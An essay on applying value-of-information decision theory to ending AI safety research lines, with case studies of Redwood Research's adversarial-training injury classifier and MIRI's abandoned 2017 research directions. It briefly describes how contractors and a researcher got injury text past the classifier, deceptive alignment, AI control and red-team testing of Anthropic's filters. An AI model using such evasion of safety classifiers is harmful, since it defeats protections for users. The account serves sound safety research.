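# Ending a line of AI safety research: value of information and opportunity cost

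## What ending a research line means, and how to value more evidence

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers organise much of it into research lines, which are sustained programmes of work on one safety method (such as a technique for telling when a chatbot is lying) or one threat (such as a chatbot helping an amateur make a pathogen). A line usually spans several projects. Lines end because their people and computing power could be used for something else. The branch of decision theory that puts a value on information gives a fairly precise account of when a line should end, or at least of what someone has to believe to end it.

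A team partway through a line of research can continue, stop, or run one more test and let the result decide. A firm with a pilot project faces a similar choice. The steel maker Nucor built a pilot plant for a new casting process in 1989 and only began to build more in 1992. *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (Kwon and Lippman, 2010) uses Nucor as its example and models a firm that watches its pilot's noisy profits and updates its probability that the project is good. At any moment, the firm can continue the pilot, abandon it permanently, or expand. The best policy is to expand when the probability is above an upper threshold, abandon the project when it is below a lower one, and continue the pilot in between. The thresholds move closer together as profits get noisier, because the firm learns less from each month of waiting. Noisy evidence is therefore sometimes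 a reason to decide now, even though it feels like a reason to collect more.

The comparison is limited because a safety team has no stream of profits to watch. It has to work out separately how valuable a right answer would be and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### Four grounds for ending a line

A team can end a line of research because a countermeasure reliably defeats the threat, because the threat turns out to be too weak to matter, because the method keeps failing, or because other work is worth more even though the question is still open. "We've stopped working on that" could mean any of the four, and people often confuse them, although they require quite different evidence.

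A countermeasure such as a filter might block a class of attack even when attackers know how it works and do their best to get round it. If developers actually install the filter, more research into how much damage the attack could do would change nobody's plans. A filter that only blocks older attacks, or that nobody uses, leaves the threat roughly unchanged.

Showing that a threat is weak is harder than showing that it is strong, because a study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, criticize ordinary significance tests for blurring the difference between no effect and too little evidence. A failure to reject "no effect" can reflect a lack of evidence, but people then read it as evidence for leaving things as they are. They propose a third verdict besides accepting or rejecting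 a policy, which is that the answer is not yet known and another study is worth paying for. Threats from AI are harder still to rule out, because a reassuring result describes the systems that the researchers tested, and next year's systems may be more capable.

The number of times a method has failed is, by itself, a poor guide to whether to end work on it. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, work through an equivalent problem, in which a patent examiner reads down a ranked list of documents looking for an earlier invention that would block an application. Finding nothing is strong evidence that there is nothing to find if the documents read were likely to contain such an invention, but hardly any evidence if they were unlikely to.

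The same arithmetic works for a safety method, here with invented numbers. The method starts with a 50% chance of being workable, a hopeless method always fails, and this one fails three separate trials. If a workable method would have passed each trial 60% of the time, it would fail all three with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, and the chance that this method works drops from 50% to 6%. If a workable method would have passed each trial only 10% of the time, because the trials were very hard or the team was still learning how to build it, the same three failures lower the chance from 50% to 42%. Repeated failure is therefore strong evidence against a method only if the trials were fair, and people who disagree about a method usually disagree about whether its trials were fair.

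A team may also end a promising line with its question still open, because its members could do more good elsewhere. The opportunity cost of a line is the value of the best alternative use of the same people and computing power. The idea is old in the philosophy of science. *On “The Economy of Research”* (2018) describes the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's view that working scientists must choose the most promising hypotheses and lines for the resources they have, and so must weigh the expected benefits of research against its expected costs.

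Closing a question means ending work on it because the answer is now good enough that no likely finding would change what anyone does. Researchers can close a question by finding that a countermeasure works, a threat is weak, or a method fails. Stopping work means ending or reducing effort on a line of research, whether or not anyone has the answer. Better work elsewhere is a reason to stop, but it doesn't close the question.

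A team's reason for ending a line matters most to people outside the team. A good team may drop a method only because it found something it preferred to do, but a funder who hears about it may well conclude that the method does not work. Another group with cheaper staff, different skills or fewer good alternatives might be right to pick the line up. Often a team has both some evidence against a method and an attractive alternative, and neither alone would have been enough to end the line.

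### False closure and wasted effort

A team deciding whether to end a research line risks false closure, which means ending a line that would have mattered because the method would have worked or the threat was real. It also risks wasted effort if it continues a line that cannot produce useful results.

False closure can leave a serious threat unguarded or throw away a protection that would have worked. But if that risk were always enough to keep a line open, almost no line would ever close, because somebody can nearly always find a small chance that it will turn out to be vital. Continuing a dead line also wastes more than salaries and computing time. The larger loss is that its researchers aren't working on another line, which may have its own small chance of being vital. With this opportunity cost included, false closure may still be the worse mistake, but by a good deal less than it first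 appears, depending on how good the team's next-best project is.

Comparing the two mistakes requires a common unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), who set out much of the relevant mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, point out that the unit need not be money. It can be patients cured or hours of research, provided that each extra unit counts for about as much as the last. Hours of research are a convenient unit for a safety team, although converting a missed catastrophe into researcher-hours is difficult.

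### What more evidence is worth

The value of information is how much seeing evidence before making a decision improves the decision's expected result. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from learning the truth before deciding. No study can do better than that, so EVPI is the most that any research on the question can be worth to that decision. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from a particular imperfect study, averaged over its possible results.

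Peirce's "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" (1879) contains an economic model for choosing research projects, as Wible (1994) describes in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*. Raiffa and Schlaifer defined the values of perfect and sample information in their 1961 book. Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), shows how to calculate the value of removing any single uncertainty.

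Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal the truth for a fee. The most a decision maker would pay him is a benchmark for real sources of information, which can't be worth more. Peirce had earlier reasoned, under the heading *§23. Economy of Research*, that as information gets fuller and more precise, its value rises more and more slowly while its cost rises faster and faster, so on some subjects it may not be worth getting any.

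It follows from the definitions that a study that cannot change a decision has no value for that decision, however interesting it is. This is easy to accept in the abstract but hard to accept about one's own work. Skyrms gives the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. He takes it from a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good and traces versions of it back through Raiffa and Schlaifer and the statistician L. J. Savage to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

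To prove this, let g(k, j) be the expected payoff of act j if the study has result k, multiplied by the probability of that result. A team that decides now has to choose one act for all the results, so the most it can expect is max over j of Σₖ g(k, j). A team that waits for the study can choose the best act for each result, so it can expect Σₖ of max over j of g(k, j). Waiting can't give a lower total before the price of the study is subtracted, because the team can still pick the same act every time, and it gives a higher one only if the best act depends on the result. If one act is best for every result, the two totals are equal, so the study is worth nothing and a team that paid for it is worse off by the price.

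Hwang and Won (2026) make the same point about an engineering problem in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*. They simulated a controller that has to operate devices using a faulty model of them. Several corrections to the model fit the observations so far, and the controller can buy tests to tell them apart. If one route is the cheapest whatever the result of a test, the test has zero value for choosing the route, even if it would eliminate half the candidate corrections. The controller can therefore act while several corrections remain possible, and a research team can often act while many questions about its method remain unanswered.

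The value of an answer depends on what people can do with it, not just on how uncertain they are about it. In an example from Howard's paper, a company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would raise the expected profit by 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The rival bid has only twice the range, yet knowing it is worth 27 times as much, because the company can then bid just below it or stay out. A safety team might reasonably ask what it would do differently if it had the answer to each open question, before asking which question puzzles it most.

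The study can also be an analysis rather than an experiment. In a later chapter of the Howard and Matheson collection, James Matheson values a fuller analysis of the same bidding problem. In his example, thinking through the company's costs properly is worth about a third as much as the clairvoyant's answer about them. Theoretical work on a safety method can be valued in the same way.

Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. First, the study must not change what it studies. His counterexample is a film comedian who checks that a match is dry by lighting it. Second, and more of a problem for research teams, the decision-makers must expect to take the result at face value and act on it. A test is worth nothing to a team that would explain away a bad result and carry on, even if a more disciplined team would gain a lot from it.

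So far, this section has considered the value of evidence for a single decision. A study that doesn't change a team's own choice may still change a regulator's or be useful to ten other teams. Hwang and Won found a similar effect in their simulations, where a test that wasn't worth running for an isolated task could be worth running when the same device had many more tasks to come. A study may therefore be worth running even if it can't change what the team does, but someone who wants to run it anyway ought to be able to name the other decision it could affect.

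### A worked example

In an illustrative example with arbitrary units, a team gives its research line a 0.1 probability of mattering. False closure would mean a loss of 100, and wasted effort a loss of 5. Each loss is the shortfall from the best choice the team could have made, so the right choice has a loss of zero. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this shortfall an opportunity loss and show that minimising its expected value is equivalent to maximising expected utility.

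If the team closes the line now, it loses 100 with probability 0.1, which is 10 in expectation. If it continues, it loses 5 with probability 0.9, which is 4.5, so continuing is better. Someone who knew the truth would make the right choice and lose nothing, so EVPI is 4.5. The team can compute this before designing any tests, and a test that costs more than 4.5 isn't worth running, however good it is. Fletcher and Stevenson turn this into a rule that their document screeners should stop looking when perfect information is worth no more than the cost of looking.

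Now suppose the team can run a test for 1. If the line matters, the test detects this 80% of the time. If it does not matter, the test gives a false alarm 10% of the time. The joint probabilities are as follows.

| Test result | Line matters | Line does not matter | Chance of this result | Chance that the line matters, given this result | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 47% | Continue |
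| Negative | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 2.4% | Close |

A team that follows the test will still close a line that matters with probability 0.02, which adds 0.02 × 100 = 2 to the expected loss. It will continue a line that does not matter with probability 0.09, which adds 0.09 × 5 = 0.45. The expected loss is 2.45 with the test and 4.5 without it, so EVSI is 2.05. The test costs 1, so the net gain is 1.05 and the team should run it.

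The test's value of 2.05 comes entirely from the negative result, which lets the team close the line. A positive result changes nothing, because the team would have carried on without the test. On average, closing on a negative result saves 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 of wasted effort and adds a loss of 2 from false closure. The test therefore introduces a risk of false closure that the team would not otherwise run. Someone unwilling to accept that risk would have no use for the test, and would do better to say so before the team spends money on it.

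If the line matters with probability *p*, closing it has an expected loss of 100*p* and continuing has an expected loss of 5(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* = 5/105, or about 4.8%. Below that threshold the team should close the line, and above it the team should continue unless it can find a test worth running. In general, the threshold is the loss from wasted effort divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from closing a line that matters. Fletcher and Stevenson derive the same expression for a decision with four separate payoffs, where only the gap between the right and wrong choice in each state of the world matters. A team that puts the odds at fifteen to one against its line mattering can therefore still be right to continue. Two teams whose estimates fall on either side of 4.8% will reach different decisions even if they agree about everything else.

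An informative test can be worthless if no result would take the probability below the threshold. Suppose the test detects only 50% of the lines that matter, and the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. A positive result now raises the probability from 10% to about 36%, and a negative one lowers it to about 5.8%. Since 5.8% is still above the 4.8% threshold, the team continues either way, and EVSI is zero. With these costs and this false-alarm rate, a test has to detect about 60% of the lines that matter before a negative result can change the decision.

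### Limits of the method

The probabilities are judgements. Nobody measured the 0.1, and in most real cases nobody could. The losses are just as uncertain, and few people would claim to know the harm from a missed AI threat to within a factor of three. If the loss from false closure were 30 instead of 100, closing would lose only 3 in expectation against 4.5 for continuing, and the team should close at once if it had no test to run. Raiffa and Schlaifer answered this objection by arguing that people make these judgements whether or not they write them down. Statisticians who declined to state their probabilities and preferences were still making decisions, they wrote, by treating the figures .05 and .95 with superstitious awe. That seems right, and it is a reason to write the numbers down. It may also be a reason to see how far they can move before the decision changes, but it doesn't make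 them more accurate.

Another response is to do without prior probabilities. Epanomeritakis and Viviano look for the decision whose worst possible expected shortfall is smallest, and from that they calculate a break-even price for one more study, the highest cost at which it would still be worth running. They need only the existing estimate, its margin of error and the precision of the proposed follow-up. They tried this on 42 evaluations of unconditional cash programmes, assuming a $10 million roll-out of each. The median break-even price of a follow-up study was about $3,500 but the mean was $310,000, so at least for these programmes, nearly all the value of further research was in a handful of questions. If each follow-up cost $500,000, only three of the programmes would justify one.

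It is unclear how much of this applies to safety research, where many lines never produce a single estimate with a margin of error. The calculation also leaves out losses incurred while waiting for the follow-up. Epanomeritakis and Viviano defend this omission for long-running programmes and short delays, but it would be harder to defend for a threat that might arrive soon. Considering only the worst case can also bias the decision. In the worked example, the largest expected loss is 5 for a team that continues, 100 for a team that closes the line, and 21 for a team that tests and follows the result (a 20% chance of losing 100 by missing a line that matters, plus 1 for running the test). Of these three policies, the worst-case rule therefore favours continuing, however unlikely the line is to matter.

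Some evidence suggests that explicit calculation beats a rule of thumb. Fletcher and Stevenson tested their decision-based rules on collections of patents and medical studies, and these rules generally achieved higher net value than existing rules that stop once a reader has found a set share of the relevant documents. But the researchers chose the costs and payoffs used to calculate net value. Document screening also has thousands of similar cases in which someone later learns the right answer, and safety research mostly lacks such cases.

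The worked example also assumes that closing is final. If a team can easily restart a line when new evidence turns up, the loss from false closure is less than 100 and the threshold for closing rises. How far it rises depends on whether anyone would notice the new evidence and whether anyone who knows the method would still be available to use it.

Finally, a team that judges tests one at a time can turn down tests that are worth running together. The weaker test above has a 50% chance of detecting a line that matters, and its EVSI is zero. Suppose the team can run two such tests with independent errors. If both come back negative, the probability that the line matters falls to 3.3%, which is below the threshold, so the team closes the line. The expected loss under this plan is about 3.36 (2.5 from false closure and 0.86 from wasted effort), so the pair is worth about 1.14. If running each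 test adds 0.5 to the loss, the team should run both.

Hwang and Won acknowledge this weakness in their own controller, which looks only one test ahead. Howard's bidding problem has a milder version of it. The company's cost and the rival bid are independent, and knowing them is worth 1/96 and 27/96 separately but 29/96 together, slightly more than the sum. Only a company that knows both can take the contract whenever it would be profitable, at a price just under the rival's, and stay out whenever it would not. For the two weak tests, it matters a great deal that their errors are independent. If both tests always miss the same lines, the second negative result adds hardly any reason to close, and the pair is worth no more than a single test.

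## Redwood Research's injury classifier: a project its adviser says should have ended sooner

In one of its first projects, Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in 2021 to work on AI safety, tried to stop a language model from ever writing that someone got hurt. The project fell well short. The team moved on to simpler versions of the problem and gave those up after several months. The adviser to that follow-up work has since argued publicly that one or two months should have been enough. The team and its critics have both been unusually frank about the work, so it is possible to work out roughly what the team knew when it carried on and what it would have needed to know to stop.

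### The aim and the experiment

The project used fictional injuries as a stand-in for the irreversible harm that a future AI system might be able to cause with a single action. If a system could do that, a good average record would be little reassurance. One proposed remedy is adversarial training, in which people or programs search for adversarial examples, inputs built to make a model fail, and developers train the model on them so that it stops failing. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this on a task that ordinary people could judge. A language model read three sentences of a fan-fiction story and wrote a fourth. The researchers counted it as a catastrophe if the fourth sentence introduced a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. They trained a separate model, a classifier, to score each continuation for injury,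 and left the writing model unchanged. The system then generated continuations until the classifier accepted one.

In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler, who led the project, said the team had hoped for "many nines" of reliability (99.9% is three nines). It also wanted attackers to be free to write anything, whereas most academic work on adversarial examples allows only tiny changes to an existing input, usually an image. The team chose a kind of failure that no computer program could check, so that people had to decide whether each sentence contained an injury. Ziegler considered this more realistic because a team with an automatic checker might come to rely on calling it millions of times, which nobody could do with human judges.

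The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt plus a continuation. Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote snippets by hand that described an injury but got a low score, which gave 1,492 new training snippets. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those to make another 12,514. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, which gave 4,904 more. After each round the team trained a new classifier, replacing ordinary snippets with the new ones so that every classifier was trained on the same amount of data.

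The training made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors with the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to get an injury past the first classifier and 26 minutes for the last. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The comparison without the tool came from a small experiment, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 3.5. Ziegler (2022) calls this increase a tripling in the same paper's conference abstract, which is within the interval but generous.

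Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The team collected 100,033 fresh snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and the first and last classifiers each missed two of these. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the filtered system would let an injury through about three times in 100,000 before adversarial training and about twice in 100,000 after it, with margins of error far wider than the difference. These low failure rates came mostly from a very strict cut-off, which rejected any continuation that scored above roughly 0.2%. Such a strict cut-off was practical because human raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, even though the classifier rejected around a quarter of harmless snippets.

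That test was of limited use for deciding when to stop, because the first classifier missed only two injuries. Even a perfect successor would have beaten it by just two, which could easily be luck. The test could have detected damage from adversarial training, but not the extra nines of reliability the team wanted, so almost all the evidence of success came from the attack times.

### What the attack times measured

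When Redwood Research announced the results in May 2022, it described them as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal, substantially less likely. In August, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". A few weeks later, the team said that its announcement had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression.

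The team had come to suspect that much of the measured gain was an artefact. Snippets written to fool the classifier tend to share a style, and a classifier trained on thousands of them may simply learn to flag that style. This would slow down contractors who kept writing the same way but do little about other kinds of failure. Many contractors did find a simple trick and use it repeatedly. These tricks kept working because the team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool. More frequent updates would have forced the contractors to look for new ones.

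The contractors' instructions also led them to write mild cases. They had to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which is easiest with a borderline case, such as a vague hint that someone had been hurt the day before. As a result, few of the classifier's adversarial examples contained blatant injuries. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a character plainly and gruesomely dies. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass.

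Another check was at least as damaging. With a cut-off of 50% instead of the strict one, the final classifier labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most such rewrites contained an injury. It had hardly learned the adversarial examples. The team blamed the size of the model, which was small even for 2022. That is plausible, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because a bigger model might have done much better on every measure without anyone learning much about adversarial training.

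The team drew a related lesson about its choice of task. Its classifier failed mostly because it didn't understand a sentence, so the injury task was partly a test of reading comprehension. But the catastrophes that worry safety researchers require a competent system, which could avoid them by not causing them. The team concluded only that people who were making lots of mistakes wouldn't easily achieve robustness in a hard setting. It didn't claim a negative result, since its own mistakes in training could explain what it saw.

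### How the work ended

Redwood made two separate decisions. The first, in 2022, was to drop the injury task. When a reader asked why the team wasn't continuing with its list of fixes, Ziegler answered that the important ones, such as redefining an injury and training the story-writing model itself, would have meant starting almost from scratch. The team thought it could learn faster from toy problems where a program could check for failure. It was still enthusiastic about adversarial training, so it changed projects but stayed in the same line of research.

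The second decision ended this line of research, at least at Redwood. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, advised the team on its work with simpler tasks. By his account, the team tried several settings in which attackers could still use any input, made less progress than it wanted over several months, and stopped. He thinks it would have been better if the team had been able to decide that after one or two months.

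The adviser criticizes the order in which the team did things. He says it should have got to the evidence sooner, not that it had the evidence after two months and ignored it. He attributes some of the delay to unfamiliarity with earlier research, and recalls that the team was stuck for a few weeks on a problem equivalent to a standard, known one.

He also traces the trouble back to the original project, which in his view had two ambitious goals at once, attackers who could write anything and a kind of failure that only people could recognise. Redwood cared mainly about the first, he says, and had added the second somewhat arbitrarily. Ziegler's argument about realism suggests that the choice was less arbitrary than that. But even if human judgement has to come in eventually, it didn't have to come in first, and it made every round of the experiment slow. (The conference's reviewers, Steinhardt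 notes, seemed to like the human-judged part best. Acceptance at a leading conference was not much help in deciding whether the line was working.)

How much Redwood lost by spending extra months on the project depends on what the team would have done instead. Steinhardt suggested that a quicker verdict might have let Redwood try other approaches to robustness, or move sooner to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Two of Redwood's researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, look back on that period in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, and both are unenthusiastic about interpretability. Shlegeris thinks Redwood basically should not have done it, and should have thought harder about how fast AI would advance and what an overall safety plan would look like. If he is right, Redwood would have gained little by stopping early to start on interpretability.

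Shlegeris and Greenblatt remember most fondly their later work on AI control, which means safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them. The main experiments and paper took two or three people about four months, which suggests that a few months of this team's time could be worth a great deal. But the idea came out of long discussions in 2023, and nobody can say that the team would have had it in 2022 if they had been free. The opportunity cost of the extra months is hard to judge because the team didn't identify the best alternative until afterwards.

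### Whether anyone could have predicted the failure

In 2023 a group of critics published a long assessment of Redwood. They called the project's failure wholly unsurprising, since they thought it would have needed a major new insight to succeed. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial examples, with little success. On a standard image-recognition test, the best defence still got fewer than half the images right when an attacker could make only barely visible changes, and Redwood had picked the harder problem of defending against attackers with no such limit. The critics thought a proper literature review and some conversations with specialists could have saved a lot of time and money.

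Steinhardt replied that one could tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project that failed. He said much of the point of research is to show that ideas other people expect to fail can work. Colleagues had advised him against many of his own most successful projects, and they would have looked wise if those projects had failed. He said a random machine-learning researcher would probably have called Redwood's problem infeasible, but he wouldn't have treated that as a reason to avoid it. He thought Redwood chose the problem well but executed the project poorly.

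He is right that an explanation given afterwards is weak evidence, because failures that are easy to explain in hindsight were often no more obvious beforehand than the successes. But a field's record is still evidence, and anyone could have looked up the long run of failed defences before the project began. A fairer objection is that it is unclear which record to look up. Another reader of the critics' post thought that projects using people to find mistakes in text classifiers were a closer comparison than image recognition. Ziegler and colleagues named one such earlier project, on offensive language, as the most similar to their own approach, and it had reported gains in robustness.

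The result could do little to settle the argument. Suppose that, even if adversarial training was workable, a first attempt with a small model and several known mistakes had only a 10% chance of reaching the team's target. After it fell short, someone who had thought the approach 50% likely to be workable should lower that estimate to about 47%, and someone who had thought it 5% likely should lower it to 4.5%. Both can reasonably say that they expected the outcome. They disagree about how likely the approach was to be workable in the first place, and about whether a project with a small chance of success is worth trying, which depends on how valuable success would be.

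The two sides ended up close to agreement. The critics accepted that the problem had been a reasonable one to pick and rewrote their post to make that clear. They still thought that more background reading might have given the team a new idea or led it to stop earlier, but they granted that too much reading can lead researchers to dismiss ideas they ought to test. Steinhardt had conceded that unfamiliarity with the literature slowed the team down. Both would have liked the team to learn sooner that its approach wasn't working, the critics by reading more at the start and Steinhardt by beginning with a simpler experiment.

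### Steinhardt's method for finding out sooner

Steinhardt had written about this problem several years earlier, in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018). He describes making little progress for over a year, then finishing a project every four months on average after he changed his habits. He used to do the easy parts of a project first, then find that the hard part was impossible and have to throw the easy parts away.

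He advises starting with whatever is most informative per unit of time. He considers a project with several steps that must all succeed, so one failure ends it and saves the time the remaining steps would have taken. In his example, an easy step takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard step takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance.

He gives two ways to choose the order. One is to compare how much time an early failure would save on average. Doing the easy step first has a 10% chance of saving the 240 minutes the hard step would take, an average of 24 minutes. Doing the hard step first has a 60% chance of saving the 30 minutes the easy step would take, an average of 18 minutes, so the easy step should come first. This result is sensitive to the estimates. The hard step would go first if it took 2 hours or if the easy step were 95% likely to succeed.

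The other way is to give each step a failure rate and start with the highest. If a failure is equally likely to show up in any minute of work, a step with success probability *p* and duration *T* has the failure rate

f = −ln(*p*) / *T*

This is 0.105/30, or about 0.0035 per minute, for the easy step and 0.916/240, or about 0.0038 per minute, for the hard step. The hard step should now come first, though the difference is small.

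The two methods give different results because they rest on different assumptions about when a failure becomes visible. Under the first, a researcher finds out whether a step has failed only after finishing it, so a hard step that fails always takes the full 4 hours. Under the second, the failure can show up at any point, so the researcher can usually abandon the step partway through, and a failed hard step takes much less time on average. The expected length of the whole project under each assumption is as follows.

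| Order | Failure visible only at the end of a step | Failure equally likely to show up in any minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy step first | 246 minutes | 169.9 minutes |
| Hard step first | 252 minutes | 168.5 minutes |

Choosing the better order saves at most 6 minutes in this example, but learning of failures as they happen saves well over an hour whichever step comes first. Steinhardt says that both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong in practice and that the probabilities are guesses, which he sorts into rough bands. He prefers the failure rate partly because it extends easily to many steps, but the first method can also handle many steps without comparing every possible order. If failures are visible only at the end and the steps are independent, sorting the steps by (1 − *p*)/*T* gives the best order, as one can check by swapping any two neighbouring steps. The two rules nearly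 agree when every step is likely to succeed, because −ln(*p*) is then close to 1 − *p*, and they differ more for long, risky steps.

Whether failures show up as they happen or only at the end matters more for a research line than for an afternoon's work. In the first case, 2 hours without trouble on the hard step would have raised its chance of success from 40% to 63%, while in the second it would have stayed at 40%. The injury project looks much more like the second case. For months the team could see attack times going up, but the numbers that showed how little the classifier had learned came from quick checks made after publication.

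Steinhardt's remedy is to look for a cheap early test of each part before building any of it properly, which he calls de-risking. The costly part of the injury project was the apparatus of contractors, interfaces and labels, and it was fairly sure to work. The doubtful part was whether training on the failures that attackers happen to find protects a model against the ones they don't. With invented numbers, suppose that the apparatus had a 90% chance of working and took five months, while a toy version of the doubtful part had a 30% chance and took one. The failure rates would be 0.02 and 1.2 per month, so the toy version should come first by a factor of nearly 60. Nobody would need to trust those guesses very far to reach the same conclusion. Redwood did the two in the opposite order. (In the terms of expected value of sample information, or EVSI, the toy version is a less accurate study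 that could still have changed the plan while most of the money was unspent.)

A toy version can mislead, so Steinhardt argues that its failure should end the project only if the full version would fail for the same reason. A researcher who tries one way of carrying out a broad idea and sees it fail may have tested only 0.1% of the possible ways, and shouldn't conclude that the idea doesn't work. Losing enthusiasm after a few attempts doesn't rule an idea out either. Steinhardt wants researchers to explain why an attempt failed, because the explanation may rule out hundreds of others. He says he once spent months on approaches that were all failing for one reason, though he had the data to see it within a couple of weeks.

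That standard is compatible with his view that the follow-up work should have stopped after a month or two, because the team could have stopped while leaving the question open. The team never claimed to know whether the approach was at fault, the problem was just hard, or the attempt was poor.

Later work on filters supports this caution. Anthropic reported in 2025 that outside testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype set of classifiers guarding one of its models without finding one method that defeated it across most of the forbidden questions. In January 2026 it described a version that needed much less computation and refused only about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. These are the company's own figures, and the filters cover only a few chosen subjects and nobody claims they are perfect. Still, the results are far better than the 2022 classifier, which one researcher could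 beat in 40 minutes, would have suggested.

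## MIRI's 2017 research directions: stopped because progress was too slow for the deadline

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, spent about three years looking for a new way to build AI systems and gave this up as its main project in December 2020. While Redwood's critics and adviser had argued about whether Redwood's approach could ever have worked, MIRI's leaders said they didn't know whether theirs could. They stopped partly because they expected advanced AI to arrive before they found out.

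### What MIRI began in 2017

Nearly all current AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a huge set of numbers a little at a time to reduce the system's errors, so nobody designs what ends up inside. In *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, worried that a system trained for one goal might end up pursuing another. His analogy was evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who use birth control. He wanted a method that would apply as widely as gradient descent but produce systems that people could understand and direct from the start, even if it was slower or harder to use.

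The two smaller themes were finding parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently and testing in software some deep problems of AI alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend). MIRI's researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to formal logic. Soares withheld the technical details, so the public knows little more than that.

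MIRI (2017) argued for such remote work by reasoning backwards from a good outcome. The developers of the first very capable systems would need to be able to explain what every part was doing, so somebody had to steer the field towards designs that made this possible. MIRI warned donors that in an experiment most things don't work. Soares called the work's goal deconfusion, meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He said outsiders would have to judge the work mainly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

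The new work ran alongside an older line called agent foundations, the mathematical study of how a system can reason and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. Agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but Soares thought good engineers could speed up the new directions. So MIRI set out to hire about ten more research staff in two years.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

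By December 2019 MIRI had nearly met that target. It expected to have 20 researchers by February 2020 and planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021 (MIRI, 2019). It had spent about $6 million in 2019, up from $1.9 million in 2017, and budgeted $6.8 million for 2020.

In the same document, Soares reported "steady progress", though it was slower than he had expected. He felt less confused every week; for example, he might notice that order theory (the mathematics of ranking things) was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed that repairing his own ideas had taken so much time, but he expected exciting results reasonably soon. He added that this kind of research often goes years between sizeable results.

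A feeling of growing clarity is hard to check, even for the person who has it, because a researcher who feels less confused every week may be getting closer to an answer or just getting more used to a framework. Only the forecast of exciting results could clearly fail, and a year later MIRI told its newsletter readers that it had made less concrete progress than it expected. If good research can go years without a big result, one disappointing year is only modest evidence against it. Soares changed his mind by more than that evidence warrants, so either he had come to think there was less time left, or the work had given him reasons for doubt that outsiders can't see.

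MIRI (2020) published the verdict that the project had "largely failed". Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new experiments. The budget hardly changed at first. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, partly on moving people out of Berkeley during the pandemic, and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. It held no formal fundraiser that winter because its plans were too unsettled to present to donors. Spending was lowest in 2022, at $5.4 million, according to MIRI's later figures.

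The decision did not cover agent foundations. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a theory that describes an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. At least one reader took the December announcement to mean that MIRI had given up on agent foundations too, and a staff member explained that it hadn't.

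### Soares's reasons

When Soares said the project had "largely failed", he meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He couldn't say whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the domain was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Many of the staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought they might rescue the projects by finding and correcting their mistakes.

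He gave two reasons for stopping. Progress was too slow, given how hard he thought alignment was and how soon he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) might arrive. Trying to rescue the research would also have taken time away from looking for better plans.

Both are arguments from opportunity cost. Slow progress isn't evidence that a theory is false. Someone who expected to have fifty years could accept everything Soares reported and still continue the research, because when to stop depends on the deadline as well as the evidence. MIRI therefore stopped work without settling whether the theory was right.

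Soares didn't say how much time he thought was left. In 2018 he had described considerable disagreement about this inside MIRI. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was 9 years away, but one expected it to take 52. That researcher would have much less reason to stop a slow project than most of the others.

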